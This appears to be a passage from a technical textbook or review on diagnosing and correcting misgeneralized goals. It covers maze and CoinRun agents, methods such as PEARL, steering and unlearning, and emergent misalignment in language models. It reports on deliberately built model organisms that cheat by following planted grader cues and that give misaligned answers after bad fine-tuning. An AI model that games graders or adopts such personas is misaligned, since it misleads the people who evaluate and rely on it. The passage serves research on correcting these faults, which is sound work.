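The CoinRun agent had learned to move right instead of going for the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the generated levels. Doing this in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 of the 100,000 they normally used, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level. Larger percentages reduced it further.

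The baseline was how often an agent would hit the coin by accident if the coin were invisible. Even the agents that had never trained with a moved coin hit it more often than this, so "move right" was a good but incomplete description of what they had learned.

Other environments need more distinguishing cases. In the corner maze used to study minimax regret training, they had to make up about 10% of the training cases under ordinary random sampling. One likely reason is that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, unlike the small model above, isn't told what the correct action was. It has to reach the coin to learn that the coin is valuable. An agent running right through a CoinRun level will sometimes bump into the coin, but a mouse heading for the corner of a maze may never enter the branch where the cheese is.

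Evidence on how far the target has to move is mixed. When Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right of the maze, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. If the cheese is only a few squares from the corner, going to the corner takes the mouse almost all the way to it, so these mazes barely distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner.

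All of these agents trained on the varied levels from the start. *CoinRun* (2023) comes closer to correcting a proxy that an agent has already learned. Using the paper's method, ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation"), an agent trained with the coin on the right continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward information from those levels, and reportedly generalized to the correct goal. This method would help developers who can generate cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree but cannot score them.

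### A language model that finds the fault and supplies the reward

A language model can also supply the missing reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory assumed that developers couldn't change the training mazes or obtain the true reward in new ones. They used GPT-4 Turbo both to diagnose the mouse's problem and to judge its behavior. Their procedure had five steps:

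1. Train the mouse for two thirds of its 75 million steps, with the cheese in a region in the upper right of the maze. Then pause and record 300 of its paths.
2. Show recorded paths to GPT-4 and ask how the mouse might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 pointed out that training had not separated the cheese from its location.
3. Run the mouse in new mazes with the cheese anywhere, and record 158 paths.
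4. Form about 1,800 pairs of these paths and ask GPT-4 which path in each pair is better. Train a reward model on its answers.
5. Resume training in the original mazes, using the reward model instead of the original reward.

The reward model $\hat{R}$ assigns a number to each move. If $\hat{R}(\omega)$ is the total for a path ω, the model predicts that GPT-4 will prefer the first path of a pair with probability

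$$\hat{P}(\omega^1 \succ \omega^2) = \frac{e^{\hat{R}(\omega^1)}}{e^{\hat{R}(\omega^1)} + e^{\hat{R}(\omega^2)}}$$

Training adjusts $\hat{R}$ until these predictions fit GPT-4's answers as well as possible. GPT-4 tended to favor whichever path came second, so Nait El Barj and Sautory asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers.

For seven of the ten cheese-region sizes, the corrected mouse did better in new mazes than a mouse trained on the original reward for all 75 million steps. For the other three, the two did about equally well. The improvement was largest at size 4. The corrected mouse still earned the maximum reward in the training mazes. GPT-4 could solve only 10% of the mazes, but it was right 77% of the time about whether a path reached the cheese, which was apparently accurate enough to correct the mouse.

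The method didn't help when the region had size 1, so that the cheese was always in the corner. This fits the two-feature model. The last stage of training used the original mazes, where the path to the cheese was also the path to the corner. The mouse never had to choose between the two goals, so a better reward couldn't separate them.

The experiment also doesn't show how much the diagnosis contributed. The corrected mouse benefited from GPT-4's judgments about 158 paths through new mazes, while the comparison mouse received no new information. A fairer comparison would have used a reward model based on the same number of judgments about paths in the original mazes.

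### Correcting a fault with a known cue

*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the most thorough comparison of correction methods for language models. The researchers made two kinds of model organism. One cheats when a particular cue appears, so its developers can target that cue with training data. The other misbehaves across a wide range of questions, with no cue to target.

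The cheating model was GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, fine-tuned on 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In 80% of them, a cue at the start of the prompt pointed to a wrong answer. The cue might be a fragment of grading code, a metadata field, a system note or a claim that a professor had given the answer. The training responses began with normal reasoning, mentioned the cue, and then gave the answer it pointed to.

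He and colleagues measured cheating by asking the model each of 200 new questions with and without a cue. The cue-following rate is the share of questions that the model gets right without the cue but answers with the planted wrong option with it. The rate was 26.1% for the original model and 70.3% after the faulty training.

They then tried to correct the model with 1,000 different questions, all with misleading cues. These are distinguishing cases, because following the cue and solving the problem lead to different answers. They used the data in several ways:

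- **Supervised fine-tuning** trained the model to imitate sound reasoning that ended in the correct answer.
- **GRPO** (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning, had the model write four answers to each question. It rewarded the correct option with +1 and the planted one with −1.
- **PEARL** (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), their own method, extends GRPO by also making the model recover from answers that have already started to go wrong.

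They also tested gradient-ascent unlearning, which reverses ordinary training on the faulty examples to make the model less likely to reproduce them. To preserve the model's skills, the method trains it normally on questions without cues at the same time.

GRPO judges each answer relative to the others for the same question. If an answer earns reward r, and the group has mean μ and standard deviation s, its advantage is

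$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, there is nothing to learn from. This becomes a problem once the correction starts to work, because the model rarely misbehaves in its own answers and so gets little practice at recovering. PEARL deals with this as follows:

1. Before the correction, sample 50 responses to each prompt from the faulty model and keep the ones that misbehave.
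2. During training, cut these responses off at random points.
3. Have the current model continue from each cut several times, and also answer the same prompt from the beginning.
4. Compare each continuation only with others that started from the same point, and train the model only on the text it wrote itself.

The table shows the cue-following rate for GPT-OSS-20B after correction, and then after further training that might bring the behavior back.

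| Method | After correction | After 500 faulty examples | After 2,000 faulty examples | After 6,000 ordinary reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

Targeted supervised data worked very well at first. The corrected model followed cues much less often than the original GPT-OSS-20B, and its accuracy on questions without cues recovered from 45.5% to 57.2%, almost exactly its original level. PEARL did slightly better on both measures, but its 2.0% cue-following rate is only two or three questions per run, because the rate counts only questions the model could answer without the cue.

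The correction also seems to have changed the model's reasoning. In a small check on 30 questions, He and colleagues counted the correct final answers that followed reasoning leading toward the planted option. These made up 33% of the faulty model's correct answers, and at most 7% after any of the corrections.

None of the corrections was permanent. After further training on 2,000 faulty examples, the models corrected with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO both followed cues more often than the original model had. Training on ordinary reasoning examples is a more realistic test, since developers often train a model further for unrelated reasons. Although these examples had nothing to do with cues, they nearly doubled how often the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning followed cues.

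He and colleagues didn't report how the original model would respond to the same 2,000 examples under the same settings, so the rise to 35.5% could be partly due to new learning.

Gradient-ascent unlearning did much worse, leaving a cue-following rate of 44.7%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B it reduced the rate to 0.6%, the best result in the study by that measure, but the model answered only 0.7% of the questions with cues correctly, so it had stopped choosing the planted answer without learning to choose the right one.

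### The Qwen3-4B exception

On Qwen3-4B, PEARL again left less cheating than supervised fine-tuning (1.6% versus 3.9%). After 500 faulty examples, the two methods were about equal, at roughly 7.5%. After 2,000, however, the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning followed cues less often than the one corrected with PEARL.

He and colleagues suggest that the effects of supervised fine-tuning lasted longer because its data targeted the cue directly. That can't be the whole explanation, because PEARL used the same 1,000 questions. Supervised fine-tuning also targeted the cue directly on GPT-OSS-20B, but it was less durable than PEARL there. Which method is more durable may depend on the model, and two models aren't enough to show how.

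GRPO by itself failed on Qwen3-4B. The cue-following rate stayed at 74.8%, and accuracy without cues fell to 25.1%. The faulty model probably followed cues so consistently that the answers in each group differed too little for GRPO to compare usefully. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before GRPO lowered the cue-following rate to 1.3%, but accuracy without cues was only 40.8%, compared with 49.7% for PEARL.

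### Correcting a fault without a cue

For the second kind of model organism, He and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They asked eight open-ended questions 100 times each. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and they counted answers scoring below 30 as misaligned. The original model gave misaligned answers 1.45% of the time, and the fine-tuned model 29.5%.

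Because there was no cue to target, the blind retraining used 500 general safety questions with good answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. The experiment also tested three treatments designed for this kind of fault. The first trained the faulty model on 6,000 examples of secure code, and the second taught it to recognize its own writing. The third, inoculation prompting, trained the original model on the insecure code with an added instruction to be malicious, so that the model would be less likely to behave that way without the instruction.

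They then trained every model on insecure code again. They also gave the original model the same training, which provides the control that the cheating experiment lacked.

| Model | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, never faulty | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on safety data | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
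| Training on secure code | 4.6% | 11.3% | 16.8% |
| Inoculation prompting | 3.4% | 9.3% | 16.2% |
| Learning to recognize its own writing | 5.2% | 14.1% | 25.7% |
| Gradient ascent on insecure code | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO after brief supervised training | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief supervised training | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

He and colleagues describe supervised fine-tuning as fragile because misalignment in the corrected model rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. But the original model (first row), which had no old fault to reactivate, rose to 26.5% on the same data. The rebound is therefore weak evidence that the corrected model still had the fault. Blind retraining had apparently given the model some protection against learning it.

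PEARL's advantage was much larger here than in the cheating experiment, partly because PEARL generates up to three times as many responses as GRPO during training. In separate runs, GRPO's misalignment rate after 18,000 insecure examples was 3.2% with its usual number of responses and 1.5% when it generated as many as PEARL. PEARL's rate was still lower, at 0.12%.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and graded the results, so the models might have learned to score well with that grader in particular. But PEARL also had the lowest misalignment rates under three other graders. On 48 questions not used in training, it gave 2.0% misaligned answers after 18,000 insecure examples, compared with 5.9% for GRPO and 10.4% for supervised fine-tuning. PEARL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 53.3%, close to the original model's 55.2%.

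Training on ordinary reasoning data didn't bring this fault back. After 6,000 such examples, the misalignment rate of the model corrected with supervised fine-tuning fell from 3.6% to 0.9%.

### Was it the diagnosis that helped?

In these two experiments, supervised fine-tuning reduced cue-following by 92% when its data targeted the cue, and reduced misaligned answers by 87% in blind retraining on general data. The experiments measured different behaviors, cheating on a test and giving harmful advice, and a five-point change in one rate isn't equivalent to a five-point change in the other. The corrective data also differed in size, subject and source. Any of these differences could explain the gap between 92% and 87%, so comparing the two results gives almost no evidence about how much knowing the cue helps.

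A fair test would give each of several copies of one faulty model the same amount of corrective training. With the cheating model, one copy could train on 1,000 questions with the real cues, another on 1,000 with a harmless feature that the developers wrongly suspected, and a third on 1,000 ordinary questions. No published experiment appears to compare a right diagnosis, a wrong one and no diagnosis in this way.

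The closest match is *Stable but Wrong* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), in which a model searched for the best settings of five variables in an artificial problem with a known solution. In the 19 runs analyzed, the model favored a broad region that was easy to reach over a narrow, remote one that was better. The researchers then retrained it with a few added true observations relevant to this mistake, which corrected the error more effectively than the same number of general ones. Targeted evidence also did better in a second experiment, with an image classifier that had learned from biased data.

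In both experiments, correction worked better with a correct diagnosis than with none, but Zhang and colleagues knew the error in advance, so their result leaves out the effort of finding it. They also tested cases where the model's belief was already correct, and the targeted evidence did no evident harm. This suggests that a false alarm can be harmless if the new data is accurate. It doesn't cover the more worrying case, in which a model has a real fault and its developers try to fix a different one.

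*Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) reports a similar comparison for language models with emergent misalignment caused by bad medical advice. A short round of training on corrected answers reduced misalignment more than the same length of generic training. Corrected answers to other medical questions worked about as well as corrected answers to the questions that had caused the misalignment. Knowing the subject of the bad data was useful in this case, but developers would have gained little from finding the individual examples.

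## Steering and unlearning an identified goal

The corrections described so far all rely on training data. If developers have found where a model represents a goal, they can edit that representation directly, without collecting corrective examples.

### How to find and edit a direction

A layer's activations on one input form a list of numbers, h. Many concepts correspond to a direction in the space of such lists, so that activations lie further along the direction when the concept is more strongly present. To find the direction, researchers run the model on inputs where the concept is present and on similar inputs where it is absent, then subtract one average from the other:

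$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{present}} - \bar{h}_{\text{absent}}$$

This shows only that the activations differ between the two sets. To test whether the model uses the direction, researchers add a multiple of it while the model runs and see whether the behavior changes:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A positive α should strengthen the concept, and a negative α should weaken it. To delete the direction, researchers project it out, using $\hat{v}$, which is v scaled to length 1:

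$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

Steering subtracts a fixed amount along a direction, while projection subtracts however much is there. For example, a layer might have only two activations and a direction $\hat{v} = (0.8, 0.6)$. If h is (5, 0) on one input, its reading along the direction is 5 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 4. Steering with α = −2 gives (3.4, −1.2), which has a reading of 2, and projection gives (1.8, −2.4), which has a reading of 0. If h is (0.5, 1) on another input, its reading is 1. The same steering overshoots to a reading of −1, while projection again gives 0.

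Both edits can damage useful abilities. Suppose the model also uses the first activation to represent the distance to a wall. On the first input, steering lowered that activation from 5 to 3.4, and projection lowered it from 5 to 1.8. Neither edit would have affected an ability represented at right angles to $\hat{v}$.

Developers can also make either edit permanent by changing the weights. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing a bias, a constant that a layer adds to its output. For projection, they replace the weight matrix W that produces the activations with

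$$W' = (I - \hat{v}\hat{v}^{\top})\,W$$

where I is the identity matrix. That part of the network can then no longer produce any activity along $\hat{v}$. If several parts write to the same activations, developers have to edit all of them.

### Steering the mouse

The layer that Mini and colleagues edited in their maze network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. They inspected these grids with the cheese in different places and found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's location.

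To test the channels, they replaced the channels' activations with activations from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the swap should affect the mouse only when the cheese is in a different place in the other maze. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place and 11% of the time when it was in the same place. The channels therefore mostly carry the location of the cheese, but also something else.

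When Mini and colleagues set just one of the 32,768 activations to 5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze matching that activation. The edit sometimes failed to attract the mouse, as real cheese sometimes does.

To measure this, they took the cheese out, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the shortest path there:

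$$P_{\text{path}} = \Big(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/t}$$

Here t is the number of steps, and $\pi(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of making the right move $a_i$ from square $s_i$. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average over all squares was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are probabilities per step, so the difference compounds over a path. A mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time at 0.647 per step, and 2.6% at 0.695.

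Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found. This redundancy makes steering easier, because changing one copy of the information can be enough to move the mouse, but it makes removal harder, because any copy developers miss can keep the behavior going.

The edits also worked best for squares near the mouse's usual route to the corner, which suggests that the mouse still tended to head there. The 11 channels represent the intended goal, so editing them does not change the proxy goal.

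Mini and colleagues also built a steering vector for each goal. The cheese vector is the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. For the corner vector, they altered the maze so that a path reached the top right, then subtracted the original maze's activations. They measured the effects at the fork in 100 mazes.

| Edit | What the mouse did | Effect on the fault |
|---|---|---|
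| Subtract the cheese vector | Went for the cheese much less often | Made it worse |
| Add the corner vector | Went for the corner more often | Made it worse |
| Add the cheese vector | No change | None |
| Subtract the corner vector | Went for the corner as often as before | None |

The two edits that would have corrected the mouse both failed. Subtracting the cheese vector usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which may explain why adding the vector did nothing, since the network could already see the cheese. The corner result is more discouraging because Mini and colleagues could use their vector to strengthen the misgeneralized objective but not to weaken it.

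### Deleting a proxy from a classifier

Individual neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of more interpretable parts, called features:

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Each feature i has a direction $v_i$ and a strength $f_i(x)$, which is zero on most inputs. The constant b is the same for every input, and the error ε(x) is what the features don't capture.

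Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features to remove a proxy that agreed with the intended goal in every training example. They trained a classifier based on Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They then corrected it in four steps, a method they call SHIFT:

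1. Estimate how much each feature matters to the classifier's answers, by approximating how its error would change if that feature were set to zero. This left 67 features.
2. Read the passages of text that activate each feature most strongly, and judge whether the feature is relevant to a person's profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero. There were 55 of them, including features that promote words associated with women.
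4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the original data.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Classifier | Correct on profession | Answer matches gender | Correct in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features deleted | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features deleted, then further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
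| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The edited classifier did almost as well as one trained on distinguishing cases, although the researchers used none. They also didn't need to suspect gender beforehand, because they found it by reading the features. SHIFT therefore combines diagnosis with correction, and could help developers who can't build cases where the proxy and the intended goal disagree.

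The further training helped even though it used the same one-sided data that had caused the fault. The two-feature model used earlier to explain distinguishing cases shows why. If developers hold the proxy at zero, its weight stops changing, and ordinary examples strengthen only the intended feature.

The method depends on features that people can interpret. Marks and colleagues abandoned a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to choose 55 neurons to delete, accuracy in the worst group reached only 41.5%.

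It also depends on having the right features. The autoencoders' error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the activations, and a proxy could persist in that error. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated SHIFT with autoencoders specialized for a narrow subject. They uncovered relevant features that the general autoencoders had left in the error, and deleting these features improved the correction.

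Gender was easy to recognize as a proxy in this task because it plainly has nothing to do with being a professor. A feature for "top right" in the maze network would be harder to judge, since a mouse needs to know the corner's location to find its way around.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tried this on a larger model in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They used an autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. After running both versions on 44 prompts, they picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. They then steered with each one, adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and kept the ten that had the most control over misalignment.

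The strongest feature, named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and to prompts that try to make the model play such a character in chats. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

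These features don't all control the same behavior. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led GPT-4o to recommend more illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, while strengthening a satire feature did increase factual errors. Suppressing only the toxic persona feature might therefore not remove all of the misbehavior.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward because they already knew about the misbehavior, could easily elicit it, and were looking for the effects of brief fine-tuning. If a proxy formed during a model's main training, there would be no earlier version without the fault to compare with.

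Ordinary retraining also worked well on this fault. Retraining on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in a model that had been trained on insecure code. The same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the resulting model wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that data from another subject mainly suppresses the broad misalignment, while data from the same subject does more to reverse the original training.

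### What the first diagnosis missed

The search had covered only features that became more active. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most. Many relate to explaining things, answering questions or giving sensible advice. The feature with the largest drop, which OpenAI named the "assistant persona", is most active at the marker that begins each assistant message.

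Restoring this one feature reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1%. Every other feature that reversed the misalignment made the answers less coherent.

Many of the features that worked best for repair caused little misalignment when OpenAI weakened them in the original model, so they protected against the fault without driving it. Correctly diagnosing that the model had learned a toxic persona would not have been enough to find the edit with the fewest side effects.

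In another analysis, OpenAI again found many features, with labels such as "hacker", "satan" and "immoral", that could steer a model toward or away from misalignment. Mini and colleagues found the same redundancy in the maze network. Steering a model successfully with one feature therefore doesn't show that the others are inactive.

Persona vectors, also from 2025, do a similar job without an autoencoder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the procedure, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait. Researchers collect activations with and without the trait, and the difference between the two averages is the vector. They use the layer where steering has the most effect. Subtracting the vector from the activations while the model runs suppresses the trait.

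Developers can also add the vector during fine-tuning. If the training data would push the model toward flattery, adding the flattery vector supplies that push, so the weights don't have to change to provide it. The developers then remove the vector before release. This method is for preventing a fault, and developers need to know the trait before training starts.

### The same edits in four open models

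Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tried both kinds of edit on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, which produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 17–35% of the time. These are some of the best results from steering a single feature in the models trained on medical advice:

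| Model | Feature strengthened | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

Weakening a bad feature could also work. In Gemma 2, weakening a feature for megalomaniacal declarations lowered the rate to close to 1% in models trained on each of the three kinds of bad advice. Models trained on bad security advice were generally the hardest to correct. Neither kind of edit made incoherent answers less common.

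To check that the choice of feature mattered, Vetter and colleagues also steered with 50 random features per model, drawn from those that fine-tuning had changed most. In the three smaller models, these almost never made a healthy model misaligned. Their average best rate was 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2–4.6% for the features chosen by meaning. This control tested whether random features cause misalignment, but a developer with a faulty model would also want to know how often they suppress it.

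Finding the right feature took a lot of trial and error. Only 25 of the 126 chosen features could cause misalignment, and how much a feature had changed during fine-tuning didn't predict how well steering with it would work. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also didn't predict its ability to suppress it. The features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 did not consistently correct those models. Developers who find a feature that causes a fault therefore still have to test whether they can use it to correct the fault.

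### Unlearning methods

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the fault returns when the steering stops. Unlearning trains the model to lose a behavior or a piece of knowledge. Developers supply examples of what the model should lose (the forget set) and what it should keep (the retain set). Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compared three common methods in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

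| Method | Quantity to minimize | Training on the forget set | Training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | $-L_{\text{forget}} + L_{\text{retain}}$ | Makes the examples less likely | Makes the examples more likely |
| Maximizing entropy | $L_{\text{uniform}} + L_{\text{retain}}$ | Makes every possible next token equally likely | Makes the examples more likely |
| Representation misdirection | $L_{\text{misdirect}} + L_{\text{preserve}}$ | Pushes activations toward a random direction | Keeps activations as they were |

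Gradient difference has no natural stopping point. When the probability of an unwanted answer falls from 10% to 0.1%, its loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, and lowering the probability further still improves the training objective. This may be why a similar method left the cue-following Qwen3-4B model unable to choose either the planted answer or the right one. Maximizing entropy does have a stopping point, but a model that reaches it guesses at random on a four-option question.

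None of these methods teaches the model what to do instead. This is acceptable when removing dangerous knowledge, because an ignorant answer is a good outcome. But a mouse that has unlearned the way to the corner still has to reach the cheese, which is sometimes in that corner.

### Whether unlearning deletes or hides

Lee and colleagues tested the best result that training on outputs could achieve. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean so that they could try to remove the Korean. They also trained an "oracle" of the same design on the English alone, so it learned almost no Korean. Then they trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs in both languages until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable.

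Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, at several learning rates. The bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the model had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

Lee and colleagues used two controls for this comparison, the oracle and a new network with random weights that they had also trained to imitate the oracle. The new network gave nearly the same outputs as the bilingual model but relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The difference in relearning speed must therefore come from what the bilingual model's weights had kept, as the wrapper hypothesis predicts.

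This suggests that distillation could make unlearning last. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student doesn't copy a hidden ability that never affects those outputs. Lee and colleagues unlearned Korean in the bilingual model with each of the three methods, then distilled the result into a student with random weights. The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never trained on the unwanted data.

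The student also copies the teacher's defects. In the arithmetic experiment, representation misdirection left the teacher with 62% accuracy on the skills it should have kept and 6.8% on the ones it should have lost. Entropy maximization left it with 80% and 1.3%. Distillation after misdirection still slowed relearning, but less than distillation after entropy maximization did.

Training a new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it. Their method, UNDO, mixes the weights of the unlearned model with random noise N:

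$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here α sets how much of the old model to destroy, and β sets the scale of the noise. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one. A larger α requires more training but makes relearning slower. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computation as retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

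Korean and multiplication are abilities, however, and a misgeneralized objective may behave differently under distillation. If the developers' edit works only in the mazes they tested, the teacher will still go to the corner in others. A student trained on its behavior in those mazes will learn to go to the corner too, because distillation removes only what doesn't show in the teacher's behavior.

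### Choosing an edit

A developer who has identified a goal's representation has four options, which differ mainly in how long they last.

| Edit | Precision | Side effects | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | One direction, at an adjustable strength | Incoherent answers if too strong | Lasts only while developers apply it |
| Weight edit | One direction, on every input | Similar to steering, but harder to undo | Further training could reverse it |
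| Unlearning | Depends on the forget and retain sets | Damage to related skills | The model relearns quickly |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Same as the unlearned teacher | Copies the teacher's losses, and costs far more | Slow relearning, sometimes close to that of a model that never learned it |

The entry for the durability of weight edits is an inference from how fine-tuning works, not the result of a relearning experiment. One practical advantage of steering is that developers can switch it off if it does harm, but anyone with a copy of the weights can also switch it off.

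Any of these edits can look more effective than it is if the developers have found only part of the goal's representation. Suppose three channels each add 2 points to the pull of the corner, and nearby cheese has a pull of 3. The mouse goes to the corner, which has a total pull of 6. If the developers find and delete two of the channels, the corner's pull falls to 2 and the mouse goes to the cheese. But if the cheese is farther away and has a pull of only 1, the mouse will still go to the corner. The edit would pass a test with nearby cheese even though the proxy remained. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

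Developers can check whether they have found all of a goal's representation by comparing the effect of editing the model with the effect of changing its input, as Mini and colleagues did when they moved the real cheese. If deleting the known representation of the corner has less effect than walling off the corner, developers have not found all of the representation.

When a proxy shares its representation with a useful ability, locating more of the proxy doesn't help, because deleting more of it also does more damage. Strengthening the intended goal may then be safer than weakening the proxy. Restoring the assistant persona in GPT-4o corrected the model without making it incoherent, and strengthening good features worked in several of the open models. The approach failed with the mouse, which ignored the added cheese vector.

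## Removing the cause and training again

Steering and unlearning both start from the faulty model. Developers who know which part of training produced the fault can instead go back to a checkpoint saved before it appeared, correct the reward or the data, and repeat the training from there. If the correction works, the new model never learns the old proxy, so there is nothing for a wrapper to hide. Xiao and Aranguri repaired OLMo 2 this way, by relabeling the faulty pairs and repeating the preference training.

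### What a rerun requires

The developers need to know the cause well enough to change it. If they blame the wrong part of training, the rerun will reproduce the fault at full cost. They also need a checkpoint from before the cause took effect, and enough computing power to repeat everything that came afterwards. If training stage i costs $c_i$ and the fault entered at stage k of n, the rerun costs

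$$C = \sum_{i=k}^{n} c_i$$

Suppose pretraining costs 90 units, supervised fine-tuning 2 and reinforcement learning 8. Retraining from the stage where a fault entered then costs 8 units if that stage was reinforcement learning, 10 if it was fine-tuning, and 100 if it was pretraining, which is as much as training a new model.

A checkpoint can also have the fault without showing it. Developers often train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. If an earlier model had the fault, that text can pass it on, even to a model that starts from random weights. The developers then have to clean the data as well as go back to earlier weights.

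The rerun also produces a different model, which needs its own tests. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents learned different proxies when only the random seed changed.

### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how several ChatGPT models came to fill their metaphors with goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This was a habit of style rather than a goal, since nothing suggests that the models planned ways to bring up goblins or worked around obstacles to do so. The case is useful because OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward, and developers would have to do the same for a wrongly learned goal.

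In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen ChatGPT mention goblins a few times asked for the word to be included in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger one and OpenAI looked again.

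The second analysis found a trigger. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added an instruction to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The other 97.5% of responses contained the remaining 33.3%. Dividing each share of the mentions by the matching share of the responses gives the ratio between the two rates:

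$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} = \frac{26.7}{0.342} \approx 78$$

A Nerdy response therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

That still didn't establish the cause, because an instruction to be playful might produce mentions of goblins by itself. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

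OpenAI wanted playfulness, but the reward itself favored a proxy for playfulness, creature words. The reward was therefore wrong, like the one for the simulated claw, rather than ambiguous, like the mouse's.

### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instruction was present, yet goblins also became more common without it. OpenAI tracked both rates during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion, though the rate without the instruction started lower. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training to everything else. But a second reward that favored creatures everywhere could have produced the same pattern. A training run without the Nerdy reward and with everything else unchanged would have shown which explanation was right, but OpenAI doesn't describe one.

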